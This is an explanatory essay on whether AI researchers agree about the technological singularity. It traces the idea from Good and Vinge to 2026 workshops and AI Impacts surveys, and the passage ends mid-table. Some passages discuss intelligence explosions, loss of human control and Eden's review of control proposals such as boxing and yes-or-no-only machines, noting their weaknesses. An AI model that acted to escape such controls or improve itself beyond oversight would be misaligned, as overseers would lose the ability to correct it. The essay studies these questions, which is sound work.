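# Do AI researchers agree about the singularity? The evidence, and where they still differ

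## What the singularity claim says, and what agreement on it would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people drive technological change beyond human prediction or control. The idea goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, when a few mathematicians familiar with the first computers speculated about where accelerating technology might lead. Academic philosophers and AI researchers mostly ignored it for decades afterwards. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that by 2025 the chief executive of Meta was calling the prospect of an "intelligence explosion", a closely related idea, "compelling".

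Some observers now say that AI researchers no longer dispute the singularity and argue only about which algorithms would bring it about. To check that view, we first need to define what a researcher must believe to accept the singularity, and the people who made the word famous did not all believe the same thing.

### Four uses of one word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Ulam (1958) applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Ulam did not record which of them chose the word, and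 his sentence contains nothing about intelligent machines.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He was much less sure that such a machine would exist before the year 2000. He thought this only more probable than not, and labelled it as his opinion.

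Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to intelligent machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he treated superhuman intelligence as the essential feature; without it, he thought, accelerating technology would bring only a glut of riches. He described four possible routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. After that event, he argued, people's existing models of the world would no longer apply, much as an animal's experience is no guide to human civilisation. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

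The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to its widest audience and presented a gentler version of the idea. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil based his argument on long exponential trends. He estimated that the rate of technical innovation doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. He insisted that growth would stay finite, with no mathematical break in the curve, and would look like a rupture only to people who had not merged with their technology, as he expected most to do.

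An exponential curve, however steep, has a finite value on every date, whereas a true singularity reaches infinity within a finite time. The philosopher David Chalmers gave an example in *The Singularity* (2010). He supposed that machines as capable as human engineers need two years of their own working time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers noted that physics forbids this but may leave a great deal of room above the human level. He reserved the strict sense of "singularity" for this runaway to infinity. In the loose sense, the word means only rapid change with unpredictable results. He took the core sense to be Good's intelligence explosion,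 whether or not it reaches infinity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and an advocate of Good's idea, had already complained about the mixture in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. He divided the discussion into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date inventions fairly precisely. Vinge's school, the event horizon, holds that nobody can predict what a greater intelligence will do, just as you could not predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves unless you played as well as it did. The intelligence explosion school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, holds that each improvement in intelligence sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

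The three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, through the arrival of superhuman AI and on to 2099. Her forecast contradicts Vinge's claim that people cannot predict a world shaped by minds greater than their own. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion school, which expects such minds to speed up progress beyond its old rate. Yudkowsky called the blend of all three schools "Singularity paste".

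His schools overlap, so a person's own claims are a better guide than the school they belong to. Vinge based his dates largely on the steady trend in computer hardware, which is Kurzweil's method, and he expected progress to produce still more intelligent beings at ever shorter intervals, which is Good's argument. Good also wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

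### Self-improvement without an explosion

Good treated a process and its outcome as one thing, but the current literature separates them. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems improve themselves or build their successors, which then do the same. One possible outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which better AI builds still better AI and progress accelerates until years of advances take months or less. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the end state.

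The later steps in that order are not inevitable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) counts a process as recursive self-improvement whether the intelligence of successive systems explodes, progress only speeds up by some multiple, or the gains quickly fizzle out. To illustrate a fizzle, suppose the first generation of AI systems makes its successor 20 percent better at AI research, and each later gain is half the one before (10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent, and so on). Every system improves on its predecessor, but research ability never reaches 1.5 times its starting level. If each gain stays at 20 percent instead, ability doubles about every four generations. This produces steady exponential growth if each generation takes the same time, and an explosion if the generations come faster and faster.

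The "self" in "recursive self-improvement" misleads many readers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it only to describe a loop in which AI helps with the research that produces better AI, which then helps more. The help may be better code and designs, better training data, or a division of labour among many AI systems. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes research arrangements that include humans alongside AI agents, automated evaluators and computers, and says recursive improvement does not require one AI to rewrite itself.

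*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) objects that some definitions of recursive self-improvement cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly everything since the dawn of humanity. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a much narrower criterion. Each system must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the successor needs less effort to make the same improvement or can make a larger one with the same resources. These gains must also continue from one system to the next. An AI assistant that writes half of a programmer's code does not meet this criterion just by doing so, however much time it saves her. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly distinguishes research assistance, for which there is evidence, from a reliable, sustained and highly autonomous process of improvement, which remains uncertain.

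"Intelligence explosion" also has several meanings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses it only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which is close to Chalmers's strict sense, and uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems are enough to speed up progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides explosions by what has to improve: software alone, software and chip designs, or software, chip designs and chip production. A researcher could reject an explosion to infinity on grounds of physics and still expect ten years of progress in a single year. If a survey question doesn't define the term, whether she is counted as a sceptic or a believer will depend on which definition she has in mind.

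### Five claims in one

The statement that the singularity is coming contains five claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

- *Possibility*: machines can surpass people at AI research.
- *Means*: today's methods, or close successors to them, will do it.
- *Acceleration*: the gains then compound faster than the remaining problems get harder.
- *Timing*: this has begun, or will begin within a few years.
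- *Consequence*: the result outruns human affairs, beyond anyone's power to predict or control it.

The three classic authors each took a position on all five, with the methods and dates of their own time.

| Claim | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A machine can far surpass any person in every intellectual activity | Technology can create greater-than-human intelligence | Technology will match and then vastly exceed the best human traits |
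| Means | A very large artificial neural network, taught partly by reinforcement | Computers, networks, human-computer links or biology | Reverse engineering of the brain, on ever cheaper hardware |
| Acceleration | An intelligence explosion | Smarter beings at ever shorter intervals | A rate of innovation that doubles every decade |
| Timing | More probable than not before 2000 | Between 2005 and 2030 | Human-level machines by the end of the 2020s, near-vertical growth before 2050 |
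| Consequence | An unimaginable change in society | The end of the human era | A transformed world that is "still human" |

Good's prediction about timing was wrong, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine. That doesn't refute his other claims. His guess about how such a machine would be built has held up well, because today's leading AI systems are based on artificial neural networks.

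The view that researchers now argue only about algorithms implies that they dispute the means but accept the other four claims. This position is hard to hold consistently, because someone who does not know which methods will work can hardly know that they will work soon. In 2010, for example, Chalmers took the argument for an explosion seriously, but he thought that the right algorithms were missing and that "no one has come close to finding them yet". Partly for that reason, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades.

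Two researchers could both tell an interviewer that they accept the singularity, yet expect different things. One, a roboticist, is confident that machines will some day do AI research better than people, that their gains will then compound, and that human institutions will not keep up. She also thinks that language models are a dead end and that the discoveries that matter are decades away. The other is an engineer at a frontier laboratory, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that develops the most capable AI models. He thinks that current methods are sufficient and that the gains have already begun to compound. But he expects factories, hospitals and courts to absorb the results at their usual pace, and human life to stay recognisable and governable.

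The interviewer records both as believers. Both accept the claims about possibility and acceleration, but the roboticist rejects those about means and timing, the engineer rejects the one about consequence, and neither thinks the singularity in the full sense is near. They would also give a government quite different advice. The roboticist would have it pay for long-term research on control, while the engineer would have it prepare for a few years of very fast progress in software. The engineer's position is coherent, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows that AI research could speed up strongly without a matching change in the outside world, because effects there depend on broader capabilities that better algorithms improve less.

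### What people agree to, and which people

Even about a single claim, "researchers agree" can mean they agree that the question deserves study, that the thing is possible, or that it is probable. Each of these is a much stronger claim than the one before. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of a singularity would justify thinking about what forms it might take, since it would be among the most important events in the planet's history. Someone who puts the chance at 2 percent can agree with him and sign an open letter calling for research on the subject. A journalist would be wrong to count her signature as a belief in the singularity.

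Researchers can also agree that a singularity is possible without agreeing on much, because "possible" sometimes means only that no law of physics rules it out. That implies nothing about this century. A strong claim of consensus requires agreement on how probable a singularity is by a given date. Chalmers gave such an estimate for one component, putting the probability of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half. His estimate does not cover the intelligence explosion that might follow.

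Every such count also depends on who is asked. Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than a brain. As Vinge remarked, the title made this predictable, since it was unlikely to attract people who thought the project hopeless. But the participants disagreed widely about how far computers were from matching the raw power of the brain, which the title had not settled. Most thought it would take ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another suspected that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion.

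The economist Robin Hanson tried a more critical format a few years later. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. His list included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, the novelist David Brin, and Good himself. The list was sensible for a debate about ideas, but it would be useless as a sample of "researchers" because Hanson chose the names and nearly two thirds of those invited did not comment.

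Today the main choices of expert are researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences (the group surveys usually recruit), staff at frontier laboratories, and outsiders such as economists who model the growth of technology. Laboratory staff see new systems first, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on rapid progress. Economists know how earlier technologies met diminishing returns, but few have trained a large model. Kurzweil used the term "scientist's pessimism" for specialists' habit of focusing so closely on current difficulties that they underrate the tools they will have later. His example was the biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence the human genome in fifteen years. A sceptic can answer that people who know the difficulties are the ones worth asking, and that Kurzweil's argument would let a forecaster dismiss any expert who disagreed.

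The choice of who counts as an AI researcher can decide whether a survey finds agreement. Suppose that 1,000 conference authors and 100 laboratory employees are asked whether they accept the claim, and that 10 percent of the authors and 60 percent of the employees say yes. The same answers then show that about 15 percent of researchers accept the claim if everyone is pooled, 35 percent if the two groups count equally, and 60 percent if only the laboratory employees, who build frontier systems, count as researchers.

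### Majorities for each claim, and few for all five

Separate majorities do not add up to a majority for the whole. Imagine 100 researchers, of whom 90 accept possibility, 60 means, 60 acceleration, 55 timing and 60 consequence. Each claim wins its vote. If a person's opinion on one claim gives no clue to her opinion on the others, the share who accept all five is

0.90 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.55 × 0.60 ≈ 0.11,

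or about 11 people in 100. The five totals by themselves allow anything from none to 55. The number cannot exceed 55, because only 55 accept timing. It can fall to zero because the totals imply 10 + 40 + 40 + 45 + 40 = 175 rejections, more than enough for each of the 100 to reject at least one claim.

Real opinions are more closely linked than that. Anyone who thinks the compounding has already begun, or is a few years off, must accept the possibility and acceleration claims, and will nearly always accept the means claim. If all 55 people who accept the timing claim also accept those three, then between 15 and 55 people accept all five, depending on how many of the 55 accept the consequence claim. Researchers can narrow that range only by asking the same people about all five claims and reporting the combinations of answers they give.

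The same thing can happen with one person's beliefs. The probability that all five claims are true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of each later claim given that all the earlier ones are true. A researcher might give the possibility claim a probability of 0.95, the means claim 0.7 if the possibility claim is true, and each of the remaining three 0.6 if all the earlier ones are true. She thinks each claim is more likely than not, given the earlier ones, but her probability that all five are true is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 14 percent. If all five steps had the same probability, it would have to be above 87 percent for the five claims together to be more likely than not.

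Multiplying probabilities like this can also make a forecast look too unlikely. Each later probability has to assume that the earlier claims are true, which people tend to forget. If today's methods had already produced machines that surpass human AI researchers, early dates and large consequences would be much more likely than they seem without that assumption. A sceptic can also make any forecast look unlikely by splitting it into more steps and giving each one a cautious probability. Five steps at 0.9 each give 59 percent, and ten give 35 percent.

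## How the singularity became an accepted subject of research

Few people say outright that researchers have stopped disputing the singularity, and no prominent researcher seems to have claimed that the idea is settled and only the choice of algorithms remains open. The closest statements are weaker. David Wood, a co-founder of the smartphone-software company Symbian, attended the Singularity Summit, a conference on the idea, in October 2008. In *The singularity will go mainstream* (2008), he predicted that nobody could go on dismissing the concept as "irrelevant or implausible". He added that whether a singularity would actually happen was "a slightly different question". Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* (2011) said the debate was now about when the singularity would come, but also reported that a co-founder of Microsoft had just argued against expecting it soon.

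In 2026, the organisers of a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, made the statement closest to a claim about algorithms. They wrote on the workshop's website that recursive self-improvement "is no longer a speculative vision" and that the field has the ambition but lacks the methods. They were inviting papers on a much narrower subject than the singularity.

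In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) come close to the opposite conclusion, arguing that the prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes societies and only superficially about the technologies. If they are right, researchers who agree on all the technical details could still disagree about the singularity.

### An argument outside the universities

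Disagreement about the singularity was common in the 1990s, though mostly among people who already took the idea seriously. In 1998, Hanson collected comments on Vinge's concept, which led to two weeks of open discussion on the email list of the Extropians, a group that hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Several of the commenters were novelists or futurists, and they objected to different things.

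Hanson disputed the acceleration claim. He argued that an engineer who keeps making herself 1 percent smarter would become infinitely intelligent only if each further 1 percent were no harder to find than the last, and he expected the easy improvements to go first. Max More, a philosopher, had "no doubt" that human-level AI would arrive but saw no reason why superintelligence should quickly follow. He noticed that most people instead doubted human-level AI but readily accepted that superintelligence would quickly follow from it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepted that superintelligence might come suddenly, but he thought people could still predict some of what it would do. Alexander Chislenko, who worked on models of future economies, no longer expected any single turning point. He recalled calculating with his young son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept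 doubling every five years. The novelist David Brin thought a singularity highly likely, partly because he found the alternative "too awful to accept".

Few academics paid attention to the singularity at the time. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the discussion had taken place largely on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops run by the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He suspected that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" explained the "academic resistance" to it, which he called "a shame". By resistance he seems to have meant neglect more than rebuttal, since he also remarked that Good's article went largely unappreciated when it appeared. Most AI researchers in the decades before 2010 published no opinion on the singularity, which makes it harder to explain the subject's later acceptance as fading dissent.

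### What the sceptics of 2008 to 2013 disputed

Published objections became more common once the idea reached a wide audience. In June 2008, the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. In the opening article, "Waiting for the Rapture", Glenn Zorpette repeated the joke that the singularity was "the rapture of the geeks", but he also thought it was more than a branch of science fiction. The report's announcement, carried by Nanowerk News (2008), criticized the debate as "too rarely a real argument".

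The magazine did find sceptics with arguments, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and Gordon Moore, whose law singularity believers often cite. Jeff Hawkins, an inventor of handheld computers who also studied the brain, accepted that a computer might improve itself, but expected it to run into limits on how large and fast computers can be. He thought self-improvement would bring people to the same end point a little sooner, and "there would be no singularity".

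The best record of expert opinion from these years comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's professional society. In 2008 its president convened a panel of leading AI researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. They conferred remotely for several months and met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), a summary by the panel's co-chairs, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The subgroup on these questions wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were.

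The co-chairs gave no vote count or probabilities, so "overall" in their summary could mean near-unanimity or a modest majority. At least one participant held a very different view. David McAllester, a machine-learning theorist who led the discussion of long-term control, thought it inevitable that machines would one day design smarter versions of themselves, perhaps within a couple of decades. Horvitz told an American radio reporter that he had "mixed feelings" about the singularity, and that even a small chance of such scenarios justified some work in advance. The panel's instructions may also have encouraged a reassuring answer, because AAAI asked it to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures".

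In 2009, the leading researchers on the panel rejected the prediction, but in the same document some of them asked for more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms.

The mood of the field mattered too. Horvitz and Selman mentioned that AI scientists found progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". A book later reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* with a reply by the AI researcher Itamar Arel, who thought the panel's conclusions reflected disappointment that no great breakthrough had come. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove a historic mistake. If he was right about the disappointment, a run of successes would weaken the scepticism even without a new argument about intelligence explosions.

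Paul Allen, the Microsoft co-founder, and his colleague Mark Greaves published their objection in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and engineers could get that software from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, by duplicating brains, or by building an equivalent from scratch. Reaching a detailed understanding by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, would require brain science to speed up enormously, and scientists had barely begun. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reproduces, Allen and Greaves supposed that the singularity "might one day occur" but would be "a very long time coming". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expressed a similar view in his blog post *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that superintelligent AI might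 exist in a century but thought it less likely than his technically minded readers supposed.

Objections about timing can become outdated even if no one withdraws them. Allen and Greaves relied heavily on the state of brain science, but AI has since advanced mostly by the "from scratch" route, with little help from a detailed theory of the brain. Hawkins's objection doesn't depend on timing, so it is as strong or as weak today as it was in 2008.

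### "An acceptable topic"

Philosophers and computer scientists began to organise meetings on the subject at about the same time. Amnon Eden, who later ran a small think tank called the Sapience Project, set up sessions on the singularity at European conferences on computing and philosophy in Barcelona in 2009 and Munich in 2010. Eden (2016) recalled in *The Singularity Controversy* that none of the participants argued for ignoring the risks of AI, though people who held that view had little reason to submit a paper.

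Eden and three co-editors then invited advocates and critics to write for a book, and followed most of the essays with a short reply from an opponent. Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses* in April 2013, in four parts, the last devoted to scepticism. One essay in that part called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepted that change was accelerating and that superintelligence would emerge, but he would not call this a singularity because he did not think it would be a break in history. On a cosmic scale, he argued, it would matter no more than earlier steps towards complexity.

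Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence at the Australian National University, wrote in a book endorsement in March 2013 that the singularity had finally become a "socially, philosophically, and scientifically acceptable topic". His remark concerns what academics may respectably study, and doesn't show that dissent has faded. Publishers also solicit endorsements to praise a book, and Hutter had written about the singularity himself. In his own paper, he expected an explosion in the speed of computation, but "not necessarily" one in intelligence.

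Even the date when the subject became accepted is uncertain. In a note announcing his 2016 report, Eden wrote that the singularity was "(barely) a fringe academic topic" when the book came out, and that three years later it was in every magazine and had become "even more controversial".

### Alexander's list and Eden's report

Most of the famous people who brought the subject into magazines were not AI researchers. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had all warned about advanced AI, and several journalists answered that people who built AI systems, such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, were not worried. The blogger Scott Alexander recalled that in 2007 people told him to come back when somebody other than internet cranks believed in the danger. After the celebrities spoke up, the objection became that no real experts agreed with them.

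In 2015 he replied with a list of ten living researchers, plus Good and the computing pioneer Alan Turing. He accepted only professors at good universities with highly cited papers and well-regarded scientists in industry, and they had to have made strong statements about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk from superintelligent AI". The ten included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

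The list refuted the journalists' claim that no serious AI researcher was concerned, but it could not show how many were, because Alexander went looking for people who agreed. His "and/or" also grouped together people with different opinions. McAllester expected machines to redesign themselves but thought nobody could say when human-level AI would come. Legg expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s and said, "I don't know about a 'singularity'", though he expected things to become very strange afterwards. Hutter, who had doubts about an intelligence explosion, was also on the list.

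Alexander then argued that the field had no real controversy between believers and sceptics. As he read them, the sceptics kept arguing that human-level AI was nowhere near, with no obvious path to it, and that banning AI research would be foolish. The leading advocates of work on AI risk accepted both points. Both camps thought that a few bright people should start on the problem and that nobody should panic. LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the most vocal sceptic, called the singularity so distant that "we can write science fiction about it", but he also wanted researchers to think about precautions and guidelines.

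This argument is about what to do, and even there Alexander conceded "very serious differences of opinion" about how quickly people needed to act. He thought those differences depended mostly on whether progress might speed up so much in a "hard takeoff" that nobody could prepare once it had begun. He suspected that most AI researchers with opinions on the subject did not understand that possibility. A hard takeoff is an extreme form of the acceleration claim, so Alexander left the central claim in dispute even though he denied that there was a controversy.

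A year later, Eden combined the same two attitudes in a report that he wrote for policymakers and funded himself. He thought journalists and angry commentators had created "the illusion of a bitter dispute", and that experts agreed more than the public supposed about when human-level AI would come. He then rebutted several bad arguments.

Eden complained that critics kept attacking the robot uprising in *The Terminator* and attributing it to writers who had taken care to reject it. Those writers saw no reason why a machine would come to hate people, he said, but feared it would be indifferent to them. Hunters drove the sea mink to extinction without meaning to, and a superintelligence might give human beings as little thought. Eden also said commentators confused two ideas called the singularity, the threat of superintelligent machines and the promise of enhanced human beings. He rejected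 the charge that worrying about AI is hostility to technology, because engineers put safeguards on every powerful tool.

These corrections clarify the debate, but they give no reason to believe that a singularity will happen. Eden listed three open questions. The first was whether people could control machines more intelligent than themselves. He found difficulties with most of the proposals he reviewed, which included building in human values, sealing the machine off from the world, allowing it only yes-or-no answers, and banning the research. The second question was whether machines or enhanced humans would reach superintelligence first, and the third was whether anyone could prove that AI systems were becoming more intelligent at all. Critics such as Allen saw each new capability as a minor application of old technology. Without an agreed measure of machine intelligence, Eden could not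 prove them wrong, and no one could show that intelligence was accelerating. He concluded that the debate had barely begun.

### The workshops of 2026

Ten years later, in April 2026, ICLR, a leading conference, hosted a workshop in Rio de Janeiro on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. Its organisers included Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the ten living researchers on Alexander's list, and employees of Tencent, ByteDance and Meta. Tencent and Meta also sponsored it. The official ICLR abstract described recursive self-improvement as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems" and included the question of how to build its "algorithmic foundations". In ICLR's *Call For Papers*, another workshop's organisers wrote of a "growing sentiment" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most tasks.

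The self-improvement workshop accepted 110 papers, and their titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* are practical. One group asked whether language models can discover scaling laws, the patterns that relate a model's size and training to its performance. Another trained agents to make better slides for academic talks. A talk in ICLR's *Oral Session II* (2026) was about whether AI agents can automate post-training, the later stage of training that makes a raw language model useful.

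The organisers defined their subject broadly enough to include AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and robots that adjust their own controllers. Improvement that soon stops would fit as well as improvement that accelerates. They also welcomed work on safety and on how to undo a bad change. Neither the abstract nor the workshop's website mentions a singularity or an intelligence explosion, although by that summer the heads of some AI companies were saying that the singularity had begun. Turing Post, an AI newsletter, described academics as "catching up" with a framing already familiar in industry.

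### Did researchers change their minds?

The move of self-improving AI from an email list to a major conference is strong evidence that researchers can now work on it without embarrassment, but much weaker evidence of what they believe. A member of the 2009 panel who doubted the intelligence explosion could have presented a paper in Rio without changing her mind, since some of her colleagues had asked for such research in 2009.

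The two dates are hard to compare because the vocabulary changed. The panel was judging a "coming singularity", a phrase associated with utopia and catastrophe, while the workshop's researchers were asking whether a particular loop made a particular system better. Part of the apparent agreement may come from asking this smaller question, since researchers have no reason to object to a paper on post-training even if they think Vinge's end of the human era is a fantasy.

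Some sceptics may also have stopped replying. A scientist who considers an idea silly gains little by refuting it a second time, and editors have little reason to publish another refutation. But researchers who take the idea seriously can also stay silent. Around the time of Alexander's list, Russell reported that senior researchers who had never expressed concern in public were telling him privately that the field had to take the issue seriously.

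The singularity still had critics. A magazine article that a blogger reposted as *Enthusiasts and Skeptics Debate Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported that the number of sceptics had grown, and named the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier as one of them. Logan and Braga later collected a journal's special issue as *AI and the Singularity: A Fallacy or a Great Opportunity?* In 2024, the philosopher David Thorstad was still arguing against the idea in a leading philosophy journal. His paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, described the idea's supporters among AI researchers as a "nontrivial minority".

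The share of researchers who accept an intelligence explosion can rise without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers are more likely to accept it. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 10 percent of whom accept an intelligence explosion. Another 4,000 people then join, partly because the idea excites them, and 40 percent of these newcomers accept it. The overall share rises from 10 to 34 percent. Machine learning has grown very quickly, and people who attend workshops on self-improvement are even more likely to be interested in the idea than researchers in the field as a whole.

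The best evidence of a real change of mind comes from Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years later, he reported a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He attributed it to advances in machine perception. For fifty years, researchers had developed methods for reasoning and planning that assumed something else would supply the machine with perceptions, but nothing did. Stanley, the driverless car of 2005, drove around "blind", as he put it. Once machine perception began to work, engineers could connect the older methods to systems that see and hear. Neural networks had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than earlier researchers had, and many of those researchers had abandoned them. Selman acknowledged that those researchers had not predicted the success.

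Selman was describing colleagues who had seen the evidence and revised their expectations, so newcomers or new vocabulary can't easily explain his account. His account also fits Arel's suspicion that much of the panel's scepticism came from slow progress. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision on Alexander's list, similarly said he had taken the singularity very seriously since 2006, partly because of what he saw happening in his own field. If progress in perception alone could have that effect, later advances in language and programming probably had a larger one.

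Selman saw movement on two of the five claims, possibility and timing. More researchers thought that human-level AI "and beyond" was approaching. He gave no count, and he did not report in his slides that his colleagues had also come to expect the gains to compound. He found "no consensus" on how to respond.

AAAI, which had earlier treated the subject as a public anxiety to calm, returned to it in 2025 and made general intelligence one of the 17 topics in a report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Horvitz, the other co-chair of 2009, and Russell among the experts who discussed that chapter on video. But according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, most of the researchers AAAI surveyed for the report thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general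 intelligence.

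## What surveys of AI researchers have found

Workshop papers and lists of names show that some AI researchers take the singularity seriously, but only a survey can show how many. Most of the evidence comes from one series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which questioned researchers about the future of AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, it wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning venues, and it kept nearly all the questions the same so that readers could compare the rounds.

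In 2016, half of the researchers who answered thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely to be correct, and 29 percent thought it was likely to be. The median answer was the same in 2022 and 2023, although by 2023 researchers expected high-level machine intelligence much sooner.

### The four rounds

The 2016 and 2022 rounds surveyed authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which expanded the pool to six venues and received answers from 2,778 people, 15 percent of those contacted. The response rate in 2016 was somewhat higher, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods.

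AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest survey answers, which were collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, the survey team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies (10 percent). It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

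| Fielded | Respondents | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Each respondent who forecast a date gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. The average curve from the 2023 survey crosses 50 percent in 2047, which could happen even if no respondent named that year.

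All of these answers date from before 2025, so they show what the researchers thought before seeing any of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It told respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Such machines would meet the definition even if no employer used them.

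One question presented the argument for an intelligence explosion. If "AI systems do nearly all research and development", the argument goes, improvements in AI would "accelerate the pace of technological progress, including further progress in AI". As a result, technological progress could become "more than an order of magnitude faster" (more than ten times as fast) in less than five years. AI Impacts asked respondents, "How likely do you find this argument to be broadly correct?"

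A respondent can agree that a loop "could" have this effect without expecting that it will. But agreeing also means accepting a claim about technological progress in general, which includes drugs, batteries and aircraft as well as AI. An engineer who expects AI software to improve ten times as fast while laboratories and factories keep to their usual pace would have reason to call the argument unlikely, even if he expects a narrower explosion.

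In each of the other two questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and give the probability of one outcome two years and thirty years later. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the outcomes in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper, as "a dramatically increased rate of global technological advancement" and AI that is "vastly better than humans across all professions".

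### How "about even" creates a majority

The 2016 results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 232 people who judged the intelligence explosion argument chose among five answers, each representing a range of probabilities.

| Answer | Probability that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 12% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 17% |
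| About even | 41–60% | 21% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 26% |

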